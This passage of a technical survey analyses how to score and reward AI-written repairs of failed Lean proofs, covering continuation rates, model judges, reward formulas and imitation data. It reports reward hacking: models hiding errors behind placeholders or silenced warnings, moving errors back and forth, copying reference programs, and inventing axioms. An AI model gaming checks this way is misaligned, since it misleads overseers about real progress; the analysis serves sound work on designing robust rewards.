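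| Old claim gives new | New claim gives old | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A restatement |
| Yes | Not found | A weaker claim, so check the use site |
| Not found | Yes | A stronger claim, so check that it is true |
| Not found | Not found | A different claim, or a tactic that is too weak |

A failed tactic shows only that it didn't find a proof. In edit C, for example, the theorem implies the helper, but `linarith` would miss this because it doesn't search for the right values of x and y.

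It also helps to compare each new obligation with the theorem itself. Edit C does not change the claim 9 ≤ x², so comparing its old and new versions would not reveal the problem.

### Looking for a counterexample

Counterexample search takes a claim and the hypotheses available at that point, and looks for values that satisfy the hypotheses and violate the claim. For whole numbers, Lean can often evaluate the claim directly. For real numbers, it can check a proof of the negation:

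```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 3 ≤ x → 10 ≤ x^2 := by
  intro h
  have h3 := h 3 le_rfl
  norm_num at h3
```

This rules out any edit that relies on 10 ≤ x². The search is most informative when run on both versions, because replacing a false claim with a true one that still suffices is a real repair even if the number of obligations stays the same.

When the search finds no counterexample, the claim may be true or the search may have been too narrow. Numbers are easy to list, but some claims are about functions or sets. The function that is always 0 disproves the false lemma that Chung and colleagues found in the 1971 Putnam problem, but a search over small integers would not have produced that function. A prover can also try to prove the claim's negation, but that roughly doubles the computation. Claims that are too weak pass this test, as 0 ≤ ↑(a − b) did.

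The table applies these checks to several edits of the example:

| Edit | What remains to prove | Rest compiles if the claim is assumed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `nlinarith` for `linarith` | Nothing | Yes | None |
| B: claim 0 ≤ x² | 9 ≤ x² | No | None |
| C: helper for every t | 9 ≤ t² whenever 3 ≤ t | Yes | None |
| Claim 9 ≤ y, without the rewrite | 9 ≤ y | Yes | None |
| Claim 10 ≤ x², with `linarith` as last line | 10 ≤ x² | Yes | x = 3 |

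Edit C and the claim 9 ≤ y get the same results on these checks as a useful lemma would. Both restate the theorem, which is easy to see in a proof this short. In a longer proof, an obligation may differ from the theorem but be just as hard to prove, and none of these checks measures difficulty.

### The continuation rate

The continuation rate of an unfinished proof is the share of fresh attempts starting from it that end in a verified proof within a fixed budget. An attempt might be up to eight repair rounds with a particular model. To compare the rates before and after an edit, the model, prompt, round limit and time limit must stay the same. An attempt succeeds only if Lean accepts a proof of the original theorem without placeholders or new axioms.

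Suppose 3 of 32 attempts succeed from the proof before the edit and 12 of 32 succeed from the proof after it. The rates are 0.094 and 0.375, and the difference is 0.28. Its standard error is

√(0.094 × 0.906 / 32 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 32) ≈ 0.10.

The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a range of 0.09 to 0.48. The edited proof is very probably easier for this model to finish, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Detecting smaller effects takes far more attempts. An increase from 10% to 15% needs about 350 attempts on each version of the proof to reach twice its standard error.

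On a hard theorem, all 32 attempts may fail both before and after the edit. This doesn't show that the edit was useless, because the true success rate could still be as high as 9% after 32 failures. A stronger model or a larger budget may help, but the result then applies to that model and budget, since another prover may fail on a proof that this one finishes easily.

Kim and Yun use the same idea to interpret their training signal. They define the value of a partial proof as the probability that it leads to a valid one, but they don't measure it. In their simplified model, the value rises with every step that Lean accepts and falls to zero at the first error. A measured probability could behave differently, and would presumably have stayed flat or fallen after the nine useless equations in the Olympiad attempt.

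**The empty proof as a third starting point.** A prover may succeed without using the proof it received. Wang and colleagues give no count of how often Goedel-Prover-V2-8B started again from scratch, but a prover with that habit could produce 12 successes that owe nothing to the edit. A third set of attempts, starting from the theorem with no proof at all, helps to show whether that happened. Here are some hypothetical results, each out of 32:

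| Before the edit | After the edit | Empty proof | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2 | The edited proof contains something useful |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | The old text was a hindrance, and deleting it would have worked as well |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | The edit helped, but starting over is better |
| 11 | 12 | 12 | The prover probably ignores the text |

In the second row, comparing only the results before and after the edit would have made it look like a large improvement. *OProver*'s revision of the 1963 Putnam problem is an extreme case. The edit left what was in effect an empty proof, which may still have had a higher continuation rate than the first attempt.

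One can also check whether the finished proofs still contain the edited claim and use it. A stricter version locks the edited text and lets the prover fill in only the placeholders. This rules out rewriting from scratch, but a small mistake elsewhere in the locked text can make every attempt fail, even if an ordinary repair round would have fixed it.

Testing one edit from three starting points takes 96 attempts, each of which may run for several rounds. That is too much compute for every round of a repair loop. The test is better suited to a sample of edits, where the results can show how reliable the less compute-intensive tests are.

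### How much the starting proof matters

The continuation rate is useful only if the starting proof affects the outcome more than luck does. Liu, Yu and He (2026) tested this in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*. For each theorem, they took ten wrong proofs and ran five separate series of up to 32 repair rounds from each.

The starting proof often made a large difference. For one theorem, four of the ten wrong proofs usually led to a correct proof within a few rounds, while two others rarely did. For another, at least two wrong proofs never led to a correct proof in five runs, and one reliably did.

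Liu and colleagues then measured how much the number of rounds needed varied for each of nine theorems. The standard deviation averaged 3.36 rounds between different starting proofs and 2.41 between reruns from the same proof. It was larger between starting proofs for six theorems, larger between reruns for two, and zero in both cases for one. The calculation counts a failed run as a success in round 32, which probably understates the differences, since a hopeless proof might need hundreds of rounds.

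So the quality of an unfinished proof is at least partly measurable, but luck also matters, and a single run from each version is weak evidence of which is better. The experiment compares unrelated wrong proofs of the same theorem, not a proof with its own revision, so it doesn't show how much a typical edit changes the chances of success.

### A judge that accepts or rejects each revision

Liu and colleagues built a search system around this finding. It first tries standard tactics. If those fail, GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-v2-7B, which specialises in Lean, each write a proof. If neither proof is correct, a judge picks the more promising one as the current best, and repair rounds start from there.

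An ordinary repair loop always continues from the latest revision, but in this system the judge first decides whether each revision should replace the current best proof. The judge, also GPT-5-mini, receives the theorem, the surrounding Lean code, and both proofs with their errors. It is prompted to consider which errors are easier to resolve, which proof leaves fewer or simpler subgoals, and which has the sounder strategy. After several rejections in a row, the system requests new proofs from both models and starts again.

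The main test used theorems from seven Lean projects. The system was limited to 32 model calls per theorem. Its success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for its two models with 32 samples each, and it used 21.9% fewer calls. Repair rounds produced about 30% of the verified proofs.

Even on runs that ended in a proof, the judge rejected 50.4% of the proposals on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that revisions often introduce new errors or abandon a promising direction. That may be true, but the figure doesn't show that the judge's decisions were right, since accepting or rejecting at random with equal probability would also reject about half. It also isn't a rate of shallow repairs, because the judge may reject a real repair or accept a moved error.

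They also report that, among solved runs in which the last step before success followed a comparison, 39.5% succeeded from the older proof the judge had kept. Without the judge, the newest revision would have overwritten those proofs, but it is unknown whether the runs would then have failed.

A better test of the judge is to replace it with a random choice. The system then solved 57.16% of the theorems, compared with 59.28% with the judge. Based on the pass rates for individual projects, the difference is roughly six theorems out of about 330. The paper generally reports one run per setting, so another run could change that difference considerably. The judge more clearly reduced the number of proofs the general-purpose model wrote, from 10.08 per theorem with random choice to 6.54. The total cost barely changed, at $1.14 and $1.10, because the comparisons cost money too.

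Liu and colleagues warn that their judge may not always reflect true proof progress, and they suggest using an independent judge or a reward model grounded in the checker's results. For each theorem, their fifty repeated runs show which of the ten wrong proofs are easiest to finish, so a small check could test whether the judge prefers those proofs. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### How well models judge proofs

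Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested judges on 250 pairs of proofs, each with one correct and one incorrect proof of the same competition problem. They produced the incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- making one small change to a correct proof, such as swapping two hypotheses;
- adding comments that defend a wrong proof;
- writing Python code in place of a Lean proof;
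- imitating mistakes that provers commonly make;
- writing a long, elaborate proof that fails.

In the pairwise test, a judge gets credit only if it chooses the correct proof in both orders. Independent coin flips would score 25%, and a judge that always picks the first proof would score zero. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%. The best model trained specifically as a judge scored 44.4%. The best specialised Lean prover scored 24.4%, so being good at writing proofs evidently doesn't guarantee being good at judging them. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn mainly from correct proofs and get little practice at finding errors.

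DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always chose whichever proof came first. It chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. In a repair loop that lists the current proof first, a judge with this bias would reject almost every revision. Liu and colleagues use a different model as their judge, but they appear to list the current proof first, and their paper describes no check with the order reversed.

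Scores also varied with the kind of error. The judge model CompassJudger-14B identified all 50 pairs with Python code, which can be recognised without understanding the mathematics, but only 2% of the pairs with a long wrong proof. Claude Opus 4.5 led overall, and its lowest score was 46%, on the single small changes. The same model generated the errors, which may have helped it.

A repair loop has to rank two proofs that both fail, but the benchmark tests whether a judge can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one, which Lean can already do. The benchmark counts a proof with one swapped hypothesis as incorrect, even though it may be one edit away from completion. Its judges also didn't receive Lean's error messages, whereas the judge in Liu and colleagues' system does. The scores are still a reason for doubt, because a judge that often can't recognise a finished proof may also struggle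 to tell which of two broken ones is closer to completion, though newer models may do better.

### Predicting the remaining steps

In earlier work, *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to estimate from a proof state how many tactics are still needed to complete the proof. For training data, they searched for proofs, kept the shortest one found for each theorem, and labelled every state in it with the number of steps left.

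With the earlier tactics included in the input, the model predicted the number of remaining steps with a reported accuracy of 75.8% and an average error of 3.15 steps. Without them, accuracy fell to 62.5% and the average error rose to 5.08 steps. Even with the earlier tactics, the average error was 1.12 steps for states in the group with the shortest proofs (one to five steps). Many repairs save only a step or two, so the prediction is often too coarse to detect them.

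The predictions improved proof search when they had a small weight. A search that ranked states by the probability of their tactics solved 41.4% of the test theorems. Giving the predicted steps a weight of 0.2 raised this to 45.2%, but a search that used them alone solved 18.5%.

The training data may explain part of that collapse. All the states came from successful proofs, so the model had no examples of a false goal or a dead end. In one example printed in the paper, Lean could not interpret part of the theorem's statement and had put its own placeholder where the conclusion should be, yet the model predicted that one step remained.

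Step counts also depend on how much each tactic does. In the running example, 9 ≤ x² and 0 ≤ x² each take one step to prove, but only one of them helps prove the theorem.

George and colleagues hoped that later work would use the predictions as a training reward. Several later systems score states or steps for promise instead of counting the steps left. The Critic in *VERITAS* gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and the search discards states rated infeasible. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to score a proposed step out of 100, with up to 25 points each for reducing the proof burden of the main theorem, fitting the earlier steps, being specific enough to carry out in Lean, and avoiding repetition. Under the prompt's instructions, irrelevant steps should score no more than 20, but a step that doesn't reduce the burden at all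 can still score 75 on the four-part scale.

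## Rewarding a repair without paying for a moved error

A score that ranks proofs during a search does limited damage when it is wrong, because Lean still checks the result. It is riskier as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program scores a moved error as progress, training will teach the model to move errors. The risk is greatest with a fix reward, which is given for edits to a failed proof as well as for a finished proof.

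### Five ways to score the same edits

All three edits of the example start from the proof whose `linarith` step fails. Edit A replaces the tactic with `nlinarith`, edit B weakens the claim to 0 ≤ x², and edit C derives the claim from a helper that ends in `sorry`. Their scores depend on what the reward measures:

| Rule | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished proof only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
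| Reported error gone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in error count | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Later first error | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fall in open obligations | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The `linarith` message disappears after every edit, so all three earn the same reward for clearing it. Counting errors catches edit B, which swaps one error for another, but misses edit C, whose placeholder produces only a warning.

The fourth rule scores a script by the share of its lines that come before the first error, and a script without errors scores 1. The original proof fails on its first line, so it scores 0. Edit B is missing the same step but fails on the last of its three lines, so it scores two thirds.

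Only the finished-proof and obligation rules single out edit A, and both depend on counting a placeholder as open. A program that checked only for error messages would give edit C full marks under either rule.

The obligation rule also does better here because the example is simple. In the script that began with `rw [← hy]`, removing the arrow was correct but raised the number of obligations from one to three, so the rule would score that repair at −2. A model could also lower the count without proving anything by joining two unproved claims with "and" and putting a single placeholder on the result.

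Like a reward, a written instruction can be satisfied by hiding an error instead of fixing it. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a formalization of statistical learning theory in Lean, includes a prompt for eliminating Lean's warnings. When Lean warned about an unused variable, Claude Opus 4.5 had a strong tendency to put an underscore before its name, which silences the warning, instead of removing the variable. Sometimes the variable was a hypothesis that should never have been in the theorem, and the underscore hid that mistake. The prompt therefore instructs the model to remove the variable and correct whatever depended on it.

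Focusing on individual errors still helped in that project. The model tended to abandon the proof when given a long list of errors, and telling it to fix them one by one led to the largest improvement in quality that *AI4SLT* reports.

### Paying only for a finished proof

*OProver* uses the strictest of the five rules. After each repair round, the model receives

- 0.8 if Lean verifies the proof, plus 0.2 if the output also has the right format;
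- 0 otherwise.

The model gets the format bonus only with a verified proof, so the bonus gives it no incentive to neglect the mathematics. Edit B gets no reward, and Edit C presumably gets none either, since the paper describes proofs containing `sorry` as incomplete.

A real repair that doesn't finish the proof also gets no reward, and training can discourage it. For each theorem, the system runs eight attempts of up to four rounds with the smaller model, or up to two with the larger one. It then compares each round's reward with the average across all rounds for that theorem. Suppose that, with the smaller model, two attempts succeed in their third round and the other six fail in all four. Of the 30 rounds, two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. With the usual normalization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each successful round gets a score of about 3.74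 and every other round gets −0.27.

Even if the second round of a successful attempt supplied the lemma that made the third round easy, it gets −0.27, the same as a round that moved an error in a failed attempt. The reward therefore does not encourage shallow repairs, but it also ignores partial progress.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, apply a similar rule to a model that writes each proof in one go. A proof that Lean accepts receives a positive reward, and every failure receives the same penalty, whether the cause is a type mismatch, an unsolved goal or an infinite loop. This reward gives no guidance on theorems that the model always fails or always solves, so they trained on theorems that the model had solved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised their two models' scores on miniF2F from 54.9% to 56.6% and from 58.2% to 59.8%, with 32 attempts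 per problem. They had previously taught the models to check their own proofs for mistakes, and they report that this habit weakened during reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also ignore warnings as long as verification succeeds. This makes sense for their example, a redundant step, but `sorry` also produces a warning, and their description of the reward doesn't mention `sorry`. If the program treated all warnings alike, it would count edit C as a finished proof.

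Even a reward for finished proofs needs a careful definition of "finished". *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) classifies each proof as passing, failing, or containing a placeholder. A second check converts the code into a syntax tree and compares it with the original statement. The team says it added these checks to eliminate reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The tricks they are meant to catch include altered theorem conditions and axioms that the model creates to fool Lean.

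### Marking everything from the first error on as failed

Kim and Yun wanted a reward that gives more information about a failed proof than the fact that it failed. Their model writes whole proofs and never repairs them, but the same formula could score an edit.

Lean first checks the proof Y and returns g(Y), which is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. If the proof fails, let j be the position of the first tactic with an error. The k-th tactic then gets the score φ:

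- φ = 1 if g(Y) = 1;
- φ = d₁ if g(Y) = 0 and k < j;
- φ = d₂ if g(Y) = 0 and k ≥ j.

In the main experiments, d₁ is −0.05 and d₂ is −0.1. Kim and Yun call the last line of the formula first-error propagation, because one error makes every later tactic count as failed. They argue that a model writes from left to right, so whatever follows an error builds on an invalid beginning, but that isn't always true in Lean. In the original example, the two lines after the failed `linarith` are correct, and edit A uses them unchanged, yet this rule gives each of them −0.1.

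Moving the first error later raises the score of a failed proof. If each line counts as one tactic, all three lines of the original example get −0.1. After edit B, the first two lines get −0.05 and only the last gets −0.1, so the average rises from −0.1 to about −0.067. Edit C has no error, so if the verifier rejects placeholders, every line gets −0.05, the best score a failed proof can get.

Several features of the method limit the damage. Every tactic in a failed proof has a negative score, so training never encourages the proof, although it discourages some parts less than others. The gap between −0.05 and −0.1 is also small compared with the score of 1 for a tactic in a valid proof. And the method adds the tactic's score only at its first token. The first line of edit B begins with `have`, like the original line, so that line's score doesn't directly affect the choice between claiming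 9 ≤ x² and claiming 0 ≤ x². (Lean also treats the `positivity` inside the line as a tactic, and that would get the milder score.)

The preference for a later error matters most on hard theorems. The full training signal adds each tactic's score, minus the share of attempts that succeeded, to a signal for the proof as a whole. If all four attempts at a theorem fail, the whole-proof signal is the same for each, and only the position of the first error distinguishes them. The useless equations in the failed Olympiad attempt got the milder score because they came before the error.

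If a proof exceeds the 15-second time limit, all its tactics score 0, which is better than either penalty. When every attempt at a theorem fails, training therefore discourages a proof with a plain error more than one that times out.

The results show whether all this helped. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by one of the two models, STP-Lean, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem:

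| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Finished proofs only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Finished proofs and tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| The same without first-error propagation | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| The same with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

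Adding tactic scores to the reward for finished proofs gained up to 1.4 percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared without first-error propagation. Applying a tactic's score to all its tokens instead of just the first also did worse, reaching 57.8% on MiniF2F at 64 attempts.

The last row is the most relevant here because it removes any advantage from a later error. On MiniF2F, the result was slightly better with 32 attempts and slightly worse with 64. On ProofNet, it was about one percentage point lower, or about two of the 186 problems. These results give little evidence that the credit for a later first error helped, and none that it did noticeable harm. We can't tell from this experiment how the credit would work in a repair loop, where a model receives the error message and can target its edit at that error.

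### Paying for a fault that moves back and forth

In a repair loop, a model rewarded for each cleared error can earn that reward many times for the same fault. Suppose the model makes edit B, which replaces the `linarith` error with a type mismatch on the last line. In the next round it restores the claim 9 ≤ x² and the old tactic, which clears the type mismatch but brings back the `linarith` error. A reward based only on whether the last reported error has disappeared is 1 in both rounds.

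Adding a bonus b for a finished proof doesn't remove the incentive to move the error. A model that makes edit A immediately earns 1 for the cleared error plus b. A model that moves the error for seven rounds and finishes the proof in the eighth earns 8 plus b, which is 7 more regardless of the size of b.

Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each round of waiting. This makes delay less attractive, but finishing at once is better only if

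b > γ / (1 − γ).

The bonus has to be more than 9 times the reward for a cleared error when γ = 0.9, and more than 99 times when γ = 0.99. The condition is the same whether the model delays for one round or twenty.

A rule that compares error counts has a similar weakness if it rewards every decrease but does not penalize increases. The model can then earn reward by breaking a line in one round and repairing it in the next.

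*ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses an edit reward in a safer setting than repair. The model starts with a valid proof and tries to shorten it. If the new proof is also valid, the reward is the fraction by which the proof got shorter, so a proof that is a quarter shorter gets 0.25. An invalid or longer proof gets 0. Because both proofs must be valid, the model can't gain reward by leaving out a necessary step. Each training example also allows only one edit, so the model can't lengthen the proof first and then be rewarded for shortening it. Repair starts from a failed proof and usually ends with another, so length is not a useful measure there.

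### Paying for the change in a progress score

The standard cure for such loops is to give every state a score Φ and to pay for the change in it. For an edit that turns the proof s into s′, the reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Kim and Yun take this formula from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who called their paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It charges the model for lost progress at the same rate as it pays for progress gained. The next table applies it to the two edits that move the fault back and forth. Φ is the share of lines before the first error, and γ is 1 to keep the numbers simple:

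| Round | Intermediate claim after the edit | Reward for clearing the reported error | Reward for the change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ≤ x² | 1 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 9 ≤ x² | 1 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 ≤ x² | 1 | +2/3 |
| 4 | 9 ≤ x² | 1 | −2/3 |
| Total | | 4 | 0 |

With γ below 1, the rewards for a round trip from s add up to −(1 − γ²)Φ(s). This sum is never positive if Φ isn't negative, so returning to s can't produce a net gain.

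Over a whole run of T rounds, the score of every intermediate proof appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After discounting, everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(final proof) − Φ(first proof).

All runs on a given failed proof begin with the same Φ. If the program sets Φ to 0 whenever a run ends, with or without a finished proof, this term adds the same total to every run, so only the separate reward for a finished proof can make one run better than another. Under the assumptions of the 1999 paper, adding the term therefore leaves the best strategies unchanged.

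The scores in first-error propagation don't come with this guarantee. Kim and Yun show that the tactic scores for any single proof can be written as changes in some Φ, but so can any list of numbers. A genuine Φ has to depend only on the current state, whereas their formula gives the same opening tactic 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. They say they use the idea to interpret their reward, not to claim a guarantee.

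The ideal Φ is a proof's chance of success. It is zero for every failed proof under the assumption that an error can never be repaired. A repair loop would need a Φ that assigns different values to different failed proofs.

Rewarding changes in Φ stops a model from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it doesn't make Φ a good measure of progress. In the table above, a run that stops after round 3 has earned 2/3 for a proof that is no closer to completion. Setting Φ to 0 at the end removes that reward from the run's total, but doesn't necessarily deduct it from the edit that earned it. Round 1 keeps its reward, and a later round takes the deduction. If training evaluates each round by its own reward, as *OProver* does, the model still learns to make edit B.

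If Φ were based on the error count, edit C would earn the reward instead. If it were based on the number of open obligations, the model would lose 2 for removing the arrow from `rw [← hy]`. The continuation rate avoids both mistakes, but each estimate takes many attempts. The system would also have to reuse the estimate for s′ as Φ(s) in the next round, because two separate estimates for the same proof could differ by chance and would then not cancel.

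Subtracting Φ(s) doesn't always matter. Many methods compare each edit's score with the average score of several edits to the same failed proof. Φ(s) is the same for all of these edits, so it cancels out, and the comparison depends only on the Φ scores of the revised proofs.

**Partial credit from a reference proof.** *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) tested a form of partial credit on Verus, a checker for Rust programs. Much of the difficulty in Verus is in finding loop invariants, which are statements that must hold at the start of every pass through a loop. The model receives a failed proof and the error, describes a counterexample, and writes a repaired proof. It gets the main reward if Verus accepts the proof, and a smaller reward for the invariants it wrote, whether or not Verus accepts the proof. An edit that changes the program or its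 specification gets no reward.

The partial reward is a fixed weight multiplied by two fractions. The first is the share of the invariants in a verified reference proof that also appear in the repair. The second is the share of dependencies in which the prerequisite comes before the invariant that needs it. If the repair contains three of four invariants and puts two of three dependencies in the right order, the reward is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the fixed weight.

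This reward worked better than rewarding acceptance alone. On 471 test problems, the share solved in a single repair run of up to ten steps rose from 53.7% to 61.6%. The largest percentage-point gain was on programs with disguised variable names, from 58.6% to 69.9%. On 15 algorithmic problems the rate fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, but that is a difference of one problem.

The partial reward can still credit a wrong invariant. The program compares an invariant with the reference by dividing the number of distinct tokens they share by the number that appear in either, with a threshold of 0.6 for a match. Sun and colleagues use a binary search to show how a small mistake breaks a proof. The correct invariant says that all entries after position `high` exceed the target. The faulty version includes position `high` itself, so it has `high <= i` where the correct one has `high < i`. When split at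 spaces, the two statements share 9 of 10 distinct tokens, an overlap of 0.9, so the faulty invariant would get full credit.

The improved results suggest that such mistakes didn't outweigh the benefits. But the method needs a verified proof of every training problem to compare against. A repair loop working on an unsolved theorem has no such proof, so it would have to estimate progress another way.

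### When a shallow repair is the only paid answer

Even a rare shallow repair can strongly influence training if nothing else earns a reward. *Kevin* (2025) describes this problem in training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When the model couldn't write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and normalization then amplified them.

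The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a reward for clearing the reported error scores eight edits of a proof that the model can't complete. One edit replaces the failing step with `sorry` and earns 1, while the others leave the error in place and earn 0. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so the normalized score of the placeholder edit is

(1 − 1/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

If four of the eight edits had earned the reward, each of those four would have scored only 1. Training pushes the model harder towards a rewarded edit when fewer edits earn the reward. A reward for finished proofs gives all eight edits 0, so comparing them provides no training signal. When selecting cases for reinforcement learning, *OProver* leaves out theorems where all attempts fail or all succeed.

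*Kevin* switched to a more capable model, which only partly helped. On tasks that required combining several operations into one, the stronger model combined only the simple ones and left the computationally intensive operation to the existing library. This resembles a shallow repair, because the output looked like an attempt at the task but left the part worth doing undone. Stricter checks then gave no reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

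*OProver* and *Leanabell-Prover* don't reward clearing errors, so their results can't show how readily a prover would exploit such a reward. The graphics example makes it plausible that a prover would do so, particularly on theorems it can't prove.

### Learning repairs by imitation

A model can learn shallow repairs without being rewarded for them. Before reinforcement learning, *OProver* trains its model to reproduce the revised proofs from single repair rounds in runs that ended in a verified proof.

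It also discards three kinds of example:

- the failed proof is empty or malformed;
- Lean's messages are longer than 8,000 tokens;
- the new version differs from the old one by fewer than three tokens.

The filters also remove exact duplicates, but none of them checks whether an intermediate edit made progress. If a run begins with the original example, makes edit B in the second round and completes the proof in the third, both edits can enter the training set because the run ends in a verified proof. The model then learns to respond to a failed `linarith` by weakening the claim.

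The three-token filter may even favor edit B, which changes both the claim and the tactic, over the one-letter edit A.

The published totals show that unfinished answers are common. The 280,000 repair examples come from 164,000 runs, and each run can contribute at most one finished proof, so at least 116,000 examples, or about 41%, have an unfinished proof as their answer. This figure doesn't measure how many repairs are shallow, because many of the unfinished proofs may be real improvements, like the revision of the 1992 Putnam problem, and others may have removed one error on the way to removing the next.

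The later reinforcement learning gives some protection, since it scores an unfinished round below average whenever another round on the same theorem succeeds. But it scores useful unfinished repairs just as low, because it gives no credit for anything short of a finished proof. The imitation stage has the opposite problem, since it treats every edit in a successful run as good, whether or not the edit helped.

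*LongCat-Flash-Prover* also keeps complete multi-round runs when the last proof passes. If every proof in a batch fails, it starts the repair from the one with the fewest errors. This could favor a proof consisting only of `sorry`, which has no errors, unless another rule excludes it. It could also favor a proof whose missing bracket hides its other errors.

The examples of Wang and colleagues avoid the problem because the answer is always a corrected proof, but their faults are artificial. One compromise is to keep natural repair runs but examine the unfinished answers before training on them. Comparing the open obligations before and after each edit would remove edit B from the run above, but could let through an edit like C. The comparison needs only Lean, so running it on 116,000 pairs of proofs should take far less compute than estimating their continuation rates.
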